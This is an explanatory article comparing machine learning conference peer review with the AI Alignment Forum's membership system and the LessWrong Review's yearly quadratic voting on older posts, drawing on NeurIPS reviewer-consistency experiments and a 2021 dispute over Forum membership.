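# The AI Alignment Forum and the LessWrong Review as Alternatives to Peer Review

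## What peer review does, and why alignment researchers often went without it

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Much of its work has first appeared on LessWrong, a public web forum on reasoning and AI where anyone can register and post. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. Both the text and its writer receive the resulting score, called karma, and users with more karma cast stronger votes.

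Oliver Habryka's team, which runs LessWrong, launched a more selective sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, in 2018. Since 2019, the team has also held a yearly vote on older posts. Both the forum and the vote do some of what peer review does in the rest of science. To judge how well they do it, we need to know what peer review does and how well it works at conventional venues. There is unusually good evidence from machine learning, the discipline closest to alignment, because conference organisers there have run experiments on their own reviewers.

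### The process and its four jobs

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. An editor (at a conference, an "area chair") may reject a submitted manuscript without review if it breaks the rules or falls outside the venue's subject, which is known as a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor looks for a few reviewers who know the topic and have no personal tie to the authors. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, with a score or a recommendation, and the authors reply. At a journal they normally revise the paper too, sometimes over several rounds, while a conference leaves time for a written answer and some discussion. Then the editor or the chairs decide. Reviewers are almost never paid, and Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the load falls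 on graduate students, postdocs and junior professors.

Peer review does four jobs, and a venue can do one well and another badly. It finds errors, such as a gap in a proof or an experiment that lacks a control. It improves the work, since authors revise to meet objections and tend to write more carefully when they know a stranger will look for faults. It also selects papers. Nobody can read the twenty thousand that a large conference now receives, so researchers use acceptance as a guide to what deserves their time. Finally, it certifies the work for people who cannot judge it themselves, such as journalists and government officials, by signalling that experts have checked it. Selection and certification depend on the same decision, but a specialist who doubts that decision can check the paper, while an outsider has to rely on the signal.

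In most sciences all this happens at journals. In computer science, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, conferences review full papers and often have at least as much prestige as journals. Journals take submissions all year, while a conference has one deadline a year and handles thousands of papers in a batch. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually held at a conference, and each typically issues its own call for papers. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, approved 102 workshops for its December meeting. The founders of a planned Alignment journal complain that workshops filter poorly for quality and that a workshop paper does little for an academic career.

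A preprint is a paper that its authors put online, usually on the repository arXiv, before or without peer review. Preprints are so common in machine learning that they have changed the purpose of conferences. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Readers have largely selected those papers by then, so acceptance mainly certifies that they passed peer review.

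### How well the conferences do these jobs

Peer-reviewed conferences are slow for a field where new models appear every few months. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, gives that year's calendar. Authors submitted by 28 May, saw their first reviews on 3 August, had a week to respond and learned the outcome on 28 September. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years outside frontier AI. A rejected paper goes through the process again at the next venue.

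NeurIPS chairs have twice tested whether the verdicts authors wait for are reliable. As program chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, without telling the committees which papers were being reviewed twice.

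| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the two committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement to expect from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The lottery row shows how often two committees would disagree if each accepted a share *p* of the papers at random. They would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the papers, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less. Still, a fresh set of reviewers would have replaced roughly half of the accepted papers. Some of the disagreement is less alarming because many papers were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for the papers that area chairs had marked as able to go either way, the disagreement rate fell to 16%.

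Reviewers agreed more about which papers to reject than about which were best. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. When the committees picked the best papers for talks and "spotlights", one chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers from their conference seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to other venues, those with lower scores did tend to have fewer citations. Citations are a crude measure of worth, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the two results together suggest that conference reviewers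 are fairly good at screening out weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones.

To explain why reviewers disagree, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation that remains after correcting for harshness is personal opinion. They did not think this wholly bad, since two committees that simply counted a paper's references would agree perfectly and still judge it badly.

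There is less evidence on how well peer review finds errors, and it is not encouraging. In the 2021 experiment, the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Kim and colleagues cite a single small test at a major machine learning conference, in which one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. That result fits with what conferences ask of reviewers. Under the 2026 rules of ICML, another large conference, reviewers are expected to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, where authors often put their proofs.

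The load on reviewers has since grown. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and those to ICML from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers, and that the existing pool may lack expertise in new topics. The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Journals also struggle to recruit reviewers. The founders of the Alignment journal cite a survey in which 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job.

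Many reviewers now use language models. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used labels from detection software that marked 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 ICLR conference as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, as ICLR (2026) stressed, but reviewers have also admitted to using models. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using language models told Kim and colleagues that they had used one anyway. The organisers, who had watermarked the PDFs to detect this, rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken the ban.

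King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. When the AAAI conference openly added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers in its 2026 round, survey respondents rated those reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, and each cost under a dollar. AI reviews do have faults. Baumann and colleagues find that AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do, and that an automatic rewrite of a paper's prose, with no new science, raises the scores AI reviewers give it. The trouble with a covert AI review is that the author could have had much the same report before submitting, without the wait, and that the expert whose judgement the venue is certifying may not have judged the paper.

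Most of this strain came after alignment researchers had settled on the forums, so it cannot be why they went there, but peer review was already slow and arbitrary by then.

### Why alignment work fitted these venues badly

In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for volunteers to review forum posts, Habryka reported that many people in the field wanted more of a review process. In a comment on the post, the researcher Seb Farquhar listed what he saw as the main reasons his colleagues did not submit to existing venues. He wrote that these venues are very slow, with four months counting as good, and that they have few reviewers with expertise in alignment, so the reviews are poor and focus on distractions. He added that reviewers often put in little effort, and that many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper conferences accept, so they have bad experiences and give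 up.

Anyone in machine learning might complain about slow or low-effort reviews, but the shortage of expert reviewers hurt alignment in particular. This shortage tends to perpetuate itself. Conferences draw many of their reviewers from the authors who submit, and ICML requires qualified authors to serve. When researchers in a field rarely submit, few of them become reviewers, so the papers the field does submit go to people who do not know its literature. The reviews those papers receive give other researchers in the field a reason not to submit.

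Conferences also had little practice in judging much of this work. A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and shows that it beats earlier ones on a benchmark, a standard test with a score. An essay on what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal has no such score. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (adamShimi, 2021), the researcher John Wentworth said that a lot of forum work is exploratory, trying out concepts and looking for the right frame, and that people need to be able to discuss incomplete ideas. Habryka called the field "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed framework yet, and gave this as a reason he hesitated to set up an official review, since shared standards of quality are hard to create without such a framework. Conference reviewers would face the same difficulty.

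The founders of the Alignment journal add that conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding, and that people at traditional journals seldom know the alignment literature. They are promoting a new venue, as Farquhar was when he wrote his list, so both had some reason to emphasise the failings of existing ones. Alignment research also fits existing venues better than it used to. ICML now has a separate track for papers that argue a position without presenting new technical results, and safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments.

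David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, gives a less flattering account in *Publish or perish* (2023). He retells conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine learning venues. They first answered that there was no need, since everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed them, they said that they did not know how to write such papers, and then that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to. Transformer later reported these as the three reasons such researchers tend to give, but Krueger describes the post as a stylised account of a few conversations, which are too few to support that generalisation. Farquhar's list also mentions training, which lends some support to both accounts. The researchers' first answer explains why they skipped peer review without criticising it, since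 people who write only for colleagues they already know have little use for certification.

Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing shields research from competition, because newcomers have to come and ask about it and more skilled competitors stay away. Commenters mostly disliked this suggestion. They replied that anyone can read a forum post, and that an idea that appears only on a forum is easier to take without credit. One thought a likelier explanation, if publishing was worth the effort, was that researchers exaggerated the effort because writing in academic style is boring. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of not publishing and was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

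The more useful disagreement was over whether publishing was worth the lost research time. One commenter, an alignment researcher with no peer-reviewed papers from two years of full-time work, estimated that for some projects, getting into a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. Another replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. Both can be right, and whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much outsiders would have made of the work. Some testimony on this comes from a commenter who had shown forum posts to people in machine learning. The commenter said that these readers assumed an author they had never heard of was unknown for a reason, or could not tell what the text was supposed to mean.

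Several commenters recommended preprints as a compromise, which require the discipline of writing a paper without the wait for peer review. They disagreed about how readily arXiv's moderators accept forum posts converted into papers, and one conceded that authors get less feedback from posting a preprint than from submitting to peer review.

Farquhar also doubted the argument, which he had heard from others, that nothing needs fixing because alignment researchers already send drafts to their real peers and get good comments on the Alignment Forum. He thought that criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant to receive and takes work to absorb, so authors will ask for less of it than they should. Careful criticism is also hard work to write, so few people will offer it unasked.

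## The Alignment Forum: members decide what appears

The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, opened in 2015 for technical discussion of its own research problems. MIRI kept that forum separate from LessWrong. *New forum for MIRI research* (2015) explains that academics MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

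The LessWrong team took the opposite course and tied the new forum closely to LessWrong. Raymond Arnold, one of its developers, announced a test version in July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He wrote that the old site was hard to maintain and covered only one approach to alignment, while researchers with different approaches needed to talk to one another. He wanted newcomers to be able to follow and discuss their work on LessWrong, but thought the researchers also needed a "semi-private forum". One early commenter disliked the plan because it made status differences on LessWrong more explicit. The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018, and the team moved the old site's posts into it, as Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

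At launch the Forum had 50 to 100 members. They worked at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, DeepMind, OpenAI and a few similar organisations, or collaborated with people there. The team wrote in the Forum's launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They now thought a website was more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

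### How a post reaches the Forum

The Forum and LessWrong share a database and user accounts. Whatever a member posts on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment on it. The Forum shows the comments that members have written or that someone has promoted.

On LessWrong, a Forum post has one karma score that combines the votes from both sites and a second, smaller score for the Forum alone. Forum readers see only the Forum score. Arnold hoped this score would show what technical researchers thought of a post, but non-members can also vote on the Forum once their work has appeared there.

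Suppose a graduate student who is not a member posts an idea on LessWrong. The moderators there may reject the post, such as when they think a language model wrote it. Otherwise readers vote and comment, each by their own standard, and the student sees the score and the comments. Any Forum member or administrator who thinks the post belongs on the Forum can promote it. The team defines what belongs loosely, welcoming anything "you'd bring up when talking to someone at a research workshop." Once the post is on the Forum, the student can answer comments there directly and starts to collect Forum karma.

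If nobody promotes the post, the student hears nothing. One author asked on LessWrong whether silence meant that every moderator had read a post and rejected it, or that it had been overlooked. The reply was that it had more likely been overlooked. At the time, only eight people could promote a non-member's post, although any member could promote a comment or suggest a post. One of the eight admitted to promoting posts rather haphazardly.

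By 2021 any member could promote a post, but few did. One member had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post. He or she was surprised to hear Habryka describe curation as part of a member's role. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promoting. An outsider's chances therefore depended on whether one of them happened to read the post and thought to promote it.

### What a member is

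In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team defined members as people who can post and comment on the Forum without review and can promote other people's work to it. Because members can promote others' work, Habryka likened them to curators more than authors. He added that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. According to the team, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by 2021, while the Forum had between 50 and 100 members.

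The team is likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members are excited about their work. Working on alignment for a living is not enough, even if the work is very good. The software helps by suggesting authors whose posts and comments members often promote and vote up. A moderator who handled applications in the early years described a simple test of reading a person's comments and asking whether the moderator would reliably promote comments like them.

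A journal referee also helps decide what others will read. But the referee has to read an assigned paper and justify a verdict to an editor, who can ignore a careless report. A member can skip any post and gives no reasons for promoting one or passing it over. Editors also avoid referees with personal ties to the authors, whereas the FAQ has no rule against promoting a colleague's post.

The Forum vets each member once and then publishes that member's own posts without checking them first. A conference, by contrast, sends even a famous professor's paper to reviewers.

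### The dispute of 2021

Peter Hase was a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He and Owen Shen, a Forum member, wrote a long review of the field that summarised 70 papers. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), Hase wrote that he had applied for membership three times without getting a reply. He reached the moderators only because Shen knew one of them. The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it from there, but Hase and Shen saw no point in this because Shen could post it on the Forum himself.

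Shen did so in April 2021, and Hase then found that he could not answer comments on his own review. Habryka said this was a bug and promised to fix it. By then Hase had learned, about six months after first applying, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong. When Shen asked again on Hase's behalf, a moderator declined to admit him, then explained that nobody was in charge of admissions. The moderator offered to raise it with the team, but soon wrote back that he was too busy to look into it for a few weeks and suggested they try another moderator.

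Hase thought the Forum was losing useful contributors, but he worried more about its reputation. Candidates for professorships, he wrote, still kept quiet about long-term AI safety in their job talks because they expected to lose the offer if they mentioned it. If other AI researchers learned that the field's forum was effectively closed to them, they would take the field even less seriously. Sending them to LessWrong would make matters worse, since they would see it as a site about rationality. Its public controversies might also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. MIRI had kept its own forum separate in 2015 for much the same reason.

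Habryka apologised for the experience but defended the design. He said the application form only collected information for the team to use when it next invited people. Almost every researcher he consulted while setting up the Forum had said they would not take part in an open one, because nearly all open forums on the internet are bad. For them, its closed nature was "almost the full value-add". He was not very worried about how academics would react, since most academic discussion is also closed and he could think of hardly any field that discussed so much in public. He conceded that the tie to LessWrong put the field's reputation at some risk, but earlier alignment forums had usually attracted too few regular users, and many of the researchers he wanted already read LessWrong.

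Hase answered that they were using the word "closed" differently. Habryka meant that a venue sets a high bar for what it shows, while Hase meant that an outsider has no way to get in. By Hase's definition academic venues are open, because anyone may submit a paper to a conference and, if it is accepted, attend and join the discussion. He had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get the review onto the Forum. Habryka replied that the right comparison was with posting on LessWrong, which is easier than submitting to a journal and usually brings responses. He said Forum membership was closer to a seat on a conference committee, which academics also don't give out on application.

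Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and one of the eight people who had been able to promote posts, suggested that they stop using the word. He had always thought that the public could read alignment research more easily on the Forum than in academic venues. The discussion persuaded him that the Forum was also easier to contribute to. He had not thought so before because he had never regarded a LessWrong post as a submission that someone would consider, and he expected that academics would not either. This counts against the design, since outsiders were unlikely to recognise a submission process that one of its own judges had not noticed.

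Habryka was right that posting on LessWrong takes less effort than submitting a paper, but Hase hadn't received an answer. A conference has to decide on every properly submitted paper and tell its authors the result, whereas nobody at the Forum had to decide anything about a LessWrong post.

Hase also asked whether his record met the bar for membership. Habryka said that the team had considered it and thought it did not, unless he could add some highly relevant papers or very strong references. He then admitted that he had not followed the interpretability literature closely and might come to feel silly about the verdict. Hase, who worked in a neighbouring field, had the same problem with alignment researchers that they had complained of with conference reviewers, who they said did not know their subject.

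### The submission queue

In the same discussion, Hase proposed that authors should be able to ask for promotion and get a reason if refused. Habryka objected that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. He also thought that submission queues make authors resentful, because they may spend dozens of hours on a piece before learning whether anyone will see it. Hase doubted this, arguing that authors who had been told to expect a one-sentence explanation would not be angry to get one, and that getting no explanation would surely make them angrier.

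Habryka then sketched a compromise. A submission would go up on LessWrong at once, so that the author would have readers even if the Forum rejected it, and would also enter a queue for the Forum. An administrator would decide within three working days and explain any rejection in one sentence. Another commenter suggested letting members review the queue, which would be faster, but Habryka wanted his own team to run it first and learn what went wrong.

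The team introduced a very similar queue in August 2021. Non-members can now submit a post or comment on the Forum, and it appears on LessWrong immediately. The administrators decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum, and if they reject it, they send the writer at least one sentence of explanation. They may consider the reaction on LessWrong, for example by accepting a post that several members are already discussing there. Members and administrators can still promote a LessWrong post without being asked, as they could before.

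The queue entitles outsiders to an answer, much sooner than the four months that authors waited at NeurIPS in 2021. A one-sentence explanation is far less than a referee's report, so the procedure is closer to desk rejection. The author may learn why the post did not fit, but seldom learns enough to improve it. Hase had also asked the team to publish the acceptance rate for members, or examples of records that had met the standard, but the FAQ contains neither.

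### Neglect, and the Forum today

Habryka later conceded that he had neglected the Forum's design for quite a while and that it was not working very well. He was replying to a critic who had called it an echo chamber, though he said his own main criticisms were different. In another discussion, he wrote that he had never intended the Forum to be the central place for all alignment research. When he founded it, nearly everyone in the field had read the "sequences", a long series of essays on reasoning that early LessWrong users treated as a shared foundation, and the aim was simply to have a public place for discussion. The field was now much larger, and he rather wished it had another forum to go to. He was considering renaming the Alignment Forum, closing it, or starting a broader one.

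Lightcone Infrastructure, as the LessWrong team is now called, partly supports this account in its December 2025 fundraising appeal. It recalls that in 2017 newcomers could hardly learn the field from public material and depended on conversations with a few core researchers, and that the Forum was meant to change this. But the team's earlier statements were more ambitious. At launch the team described a single online hub for "all ideas in the field", and in 2021 it hoped that the Forum would become the field's archive and library. Habryka's more modest account therefore looks like a judgement made in hindsight.

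The rules have not visibly changed since. In November 2026 the Forum's introductory page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still had the 2021 text, with the same queue and a reading list that users had long ago called outdated. It also gave the membership as 50 to 100, which is the 2018 figure, so it is a poor guide to the current number.

Researchers still use the AI Alignment Forum. That month its front page had new posts on the theory of agents and on whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. But there may be less discussion than before. The *All Comments* page for 1 September 2025 listed 43 comments from the previous eleven days, about four a day, and roughly four in five were in the same four threads. The totals published in 2021 work out to eight or nine comments a day, although they may include some imported from the old MIRI site. Eleven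 days in late summer is also a small sample.

Lightcone reports that the amount of new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text, and that users published 748 posts in November. Readers now need a filter more than they did in 2018, but it is also harder for members to spot a good post by an unknown author.

Promotion mainly does one of peer review's four jobs, selection. It gives researchers a much shorter list, chosen by people who know the subject, and the team accepts that the list will leave out some good work. It also certifies posts a little within the field, since Habryka found that researchers were more comfortable linking to a post on the Forum because they could assume it was good. The signal is hard for outsiders to interpret. A post may be there because an administrator assessed it, because one member liked it,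 or because its author is a member and nobody looked at it first. The founders of the Alignment Journal similarly criticize online forums in general, which they think avoid the slowness of journals but lose certification and institutional legitimacy.

Promotion does little to find errors or improve the work, because nobody has to read a post closely or tell its author what is wrong with it. The Forum leaves that to whoever chooses to comment.

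## The LessWrong Review: judging posts a year later

Alignment Forum members mostly judge posts when they are new, before anyone knows how useful they will be. The LessWrong team built the LessWrong Review to judge posts that were at least a year old. Raymond Arnold announced it in November 2019 in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. He thought the site rewarded authors for the wrong things, because votes and comments both favoured catchy and controversial posts. Rigorous posts often drew few comments, because they left less to criticise or only specialists could respond, and readers tended to forget them once they left the front page. Arnold also thought that new posts often feel exciting, but that people can tell only later whether a post has become a helpful tool for thinking.

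Arnold took physics as his model, where new ideas go into journals and those that prove important and true end up in textbooks for the next generation. LessWrong had plenty of room for early discussion but nothing like a textbook. Its highest reward was "curation", in which moderators feature a post they think makes a good point. Arnold wanted a level above this for posts that people had scrutinised and, in most cases, rewritten at least once. He preferred to add such rewards rather than filter posts strictly at the start. He had heard many complaints about peer review, and he was unsure whether a large public or a few trusted judges would evaluate posts better. He was most confident that the process should look at older posts.

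The Review is retrospective, assessing posts after readers have had time to use them. A conference reviewer has to guess whether a paper will matter, and Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers barely correlated with later citations. A retrospective reviewer can check who has used an idea and what they did with it. But a mistake in a post can spread for a year before the Review, and the verdict comes too late for anyone who relied on the post in its first months.

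Arnold wanted the Review to give authors longer-term feedback and rewards, collect the best posts for people who do not follow the site daily, and show what users as a whole think of disputed posts, since only a vocal minority comment on them. Five years later, in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024), he put more weight on a side effect. The vote gives people a reason to spend two months arguing about how ideas fit together, which he called "sort of the main point".

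### Nomination, review and voting

In the first Review, users with at least 1,000 karma nominated posts from 2018 and described how each had been useful to them. A post needed two nominations to go further. Users then had more than a month to write reviews, and authors could reply, revise their posts or withdraw them. The team offered $2,000 in prizes to authors and up to $2,000 to reviewers.

Ben Pace, another member of the team, suggested several kinds of review in *The Review Phase* (2019). A user could report how a post had affected their thinking, place it in a wider debate as a book review would, or check one of its factual claims. Pace had at first asked reviewers whether a post belonged in the planned book, but he found that this made their reviews less useful, so he asked them to give other voters information instead.

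Arnold had planned for voters to rate each post from 1 to 10. Pace proposed quadratic voting instead, in which each further vote for the same post uses more points than the last. He argued in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019) that if every vote used the same number of points, people would put all their votes on their favourite. Needing more points for each further vote makes them compare posts and show how strongly they feel about each.

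Pace's instructions, *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020), gave each voter 500 points. The first vote for or against a post used one point, the second used two more, and the *n*th used *n* more. Casting *n* votes on a post therefore used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points.

Suppose a voter gives 20 votes to post A, 15 to B and 10 each to C and D, and casts 10 against E. The ballot uses 210 + 120 + 55 + 55 + 55 = 495 points. A twenty-first vote for A would take 21 points, enough for the first six votes for another post. A voter who cares only about A can give it at most 31 votes, using 496 points, while one who likes eleven posts equally can give each of them nine, or 99 votes in all, using 495. Voters who didn't want to do this arithmetic could sort posts into five groups, from "No" to "Crucial", and let the software convert the groups into votes.

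The number of points needed for a vote of each strength has stayed the same. Recent announcements list 1, 10 and 45 points for votes of strength 1, 4 and 9. These numbers exactly fit the quadratic function *n*(*n* + 1)/2, though one commenter objected that they are not quadratic.

Other rules have changed as the site has grown. Nomination is now a preliminary vote. A post needs two positive votes to enter the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Users can also submit work published elsewhere, which Arnold encouraged because much research on AI risk never appears on LessWrong.

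The team has also let more users vote. Only the 430 users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. Later, anyone whose account was at least two years old could vote, but votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much. Arnold disliked this sudden jump and planned a sliding scale for the Review of 2023 posts, from zero weight at zero karma to four times the basic weight at 4,000. In the Review of 2024 posts, the team multiplied each vote by the voter's "strong vote" power, the amount of karma their strongest ordinary vote adds to a post.

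Karma shows only that LessWrong users have liked someone's writing, on any subject. A popular essayist on psychology can therefore have more say over an interpretability post than an interpretability researcher who rarely uses the site does.

### How many posts survive

| | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | over 2,000 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 75 (with two or more nominations) | 671 (13.9% of those written) |
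| In the final vote | 75 (under 4% of those written) | 196 (29.2% of those nominated) |
| Selected | chosen later by the editors | 50 (25.5% of those in the final vote) |
| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 94 |
| People who voted | 59 | 363 |

The figures for 2018 come from *The Review Phase* and Pace's report on the vote, *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020). Later announcements give 1,500 posts for 2018, which would raise the share in the final vote to 5%. Pace counted 120 reviews, while the *Review Voting Thread*, which the team posted during the next Review, gives 118.

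Nominating a post has become much easier, since a user now only has to click a button. Users nominated 121 posts in the second Review, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) reports 291 nominated posts from 2021 and 339 from 2022. But the later stages remove most of the extra posts. About 4% of the posts from 2024 reached the final vote, close to the share in the first Review, and about 1% were among the 50 winners.

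The team asks people to vote on at least six posts, but only 135 of the 363 voters in the Review of 2024 posts did so. That Review opened on 1 December 2025, so a Review of 2025 posts is due, but the team does not appear to have announced one as of 5 December 2026.

### From printed books to a web page

The winners of the first Review went into print. Arnold thought a book would give authors an extra reason to tidy up old posts, because a book is harder to correct than a web page. Pace planned to take posts from the top of the ranking until he had about 100,000 words, which he expected to mean 25 to 30 posts. The editors needed each author's consent and kept the right to depart from the ranking. They also had to rework posts that relied on hyperlinks.

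The team opened pre-orders for the resulting book, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, on 1 December 2020. *The Engines of Cognition* and *The Carving of Reality* followed, with posts from 2019 and 2020 respectively. Some users had doubted that a book was worth the effort. Because so few people had voted, one user suspected that the team mainly wanted to be able to say it had published a book.

According to the announcements for 2023 and 2024, winners get a place on a web page called Best of LessWrong; neither mentions a printed book. The sites also feature winning posts in "spotlights" on their front pages. Since the Review of 2023 posts, any review with at least 10 karma appears beside the post it discusses. Arnold made this change because reviewers had little incentive to write careful reviews that nobody would see later. When a post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely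 even if they are trying to cause harm, did well in the Review, the page also showed John Wentworth's case against it. Most journals do not publish a referee's objections beside the paper. The Alignment Journal, which opened for submissions in October 2026, plans something similar by publishing summaries of its reviews. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, count these summaries among the journal's main innovations.

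### Can the voters judge alignment research?

Before the first vote, Pace acknowledged that many users could not tell which alignment posts were good. He answered that some of these posts help anyone who wants to think clearly, and that users could skip posts they felt unable to judge or rely on the opinions of people they trusted, as he did with researchers such as Paul Christiano. Deferring is a sensible way for a reader to form a view, but it makes the vote totals less informative, because if ten voters defer to Christiano, the total counts his opinion ten times.

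The median post in the first Review also had only 17 voters, and Pace estimated that two or three people casting moderately strong votes could move a post about ten places. He trusted the ranking only to within about ten places. The team had listed the posts in a fixed order for the first half of the voting period, and those near the top got 15–30% more voters.

The team also counted the votes of Alignment Forum users separately. The technical post *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?* moved into their overall top ten, so the people most familiar with the subject ranked at least some of the work differently than voters as a whole.

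These small numbers left room for strategic voting. Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, told Pace that people tend to vote strategically when there are factions, and that quadratic voting does not protect against factions that coordinate. The obvious factions on LessWrong are people who come for AI and people who come for essays on reasoning. Twenty of the 75 posts in the first Review were about AI, and casting four votes against each would have used 200 of a voter's 500 points. Three voters doing this would have lowered every AI post's score by 12, enough to drop each about ten places.

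There is no sign that anyone did so. AI posts made up 27% of the ballot but took six of the top fifteen places. Quinn himself could not think of a much better system, and he called the Review nearly the ideal use for quadratic voting because the voters were engaged and mostly respected one another.

Commenters also noticed ways for voters to get more out of their points. Someone who expects a post to win easily can use their votes elsewhere, which makes the post look less valued than it is. A voter can also lower every vote by one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This saves *n* points on a post with *n* votes but uses one point on each post that had no votes, so it helps only people who have cast many positive votes. It would have increased the points needed for the ballot described above.

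Personal reputation had a clearer effect. In the discussion *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* (2020), one commenter worried that voters had ranked posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness. The commenter cited *Affordance Widths*, a post by an unpopular author that scored −140. The commenter thought its model was basically true and doubted that people would have scored it so low without knowing who wrote it. The team had hidden authors' names on the voting page, but regular readers could recognise the posts. It has since stopped hiding names and puts more effort into helping people sort through the posts.

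The Review's scores differ considerably from the original karma scores. A user who compared the two for posts from 2018 found a correlation of 0.355, or 0.425 with the post *Affordance Widths* excluded. Even at the higher figure, karma accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the Review's scores. The relationship was fairly steady up to about 150 karma but hard to see above that, perhaps because popular posts attract votes simply by being visible. Some of the difference must be noise, since few people voted, and the low correlation doesn't show which score better reflects quality.

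### The trial of alignment reviews

Votes can select posts, but authors have to rely on written reviews to learn what is wrong with them. Habryka tried to get more of these reviews for alignment research during the Review of 2021 posts, which began in December 2022. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts, about 30% of the total. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, he asked the people who had told him that the field needed a review process to try writing for this one, which he called a "test bed and bandaid" for something better. He expected people to read the leading posts for years and perhaps base research on them, so he thought each deserved a fairly deep review. Reviewing a set of dialogues about MIRI's views had already given him useful directions for his own work.

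Rohin Shah, whom Habryka had named as one of those people, was not optimistic. He had often complained that alignment posts were conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. To fix this, he wrote, reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. He wanted reviewers to examine the details, but expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. In his experience, academic reviewers spend most of their effort on details, while commenters on the two forums rarely did and often knew too little machine learning to assess a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher Habryka had named, said he felt the same way about a review on the Alignment Forum.

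Another commenter pointed out that a reviewer can catch an author's mistakes without being a better thinker, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated his argument, but he still did not expect reviewers to catch problems.

Arnold thought the doubters' position was self-defeating. They presumably believed they reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, so they could write the good reviews themselves. He accepted that this might not be worth their time, but he thought a single thoughtful review was useful even if few others took part, and that the habit of reviewing could grow from year to year. If a winning post was controversial, the collection could include short dissents from other researchers.

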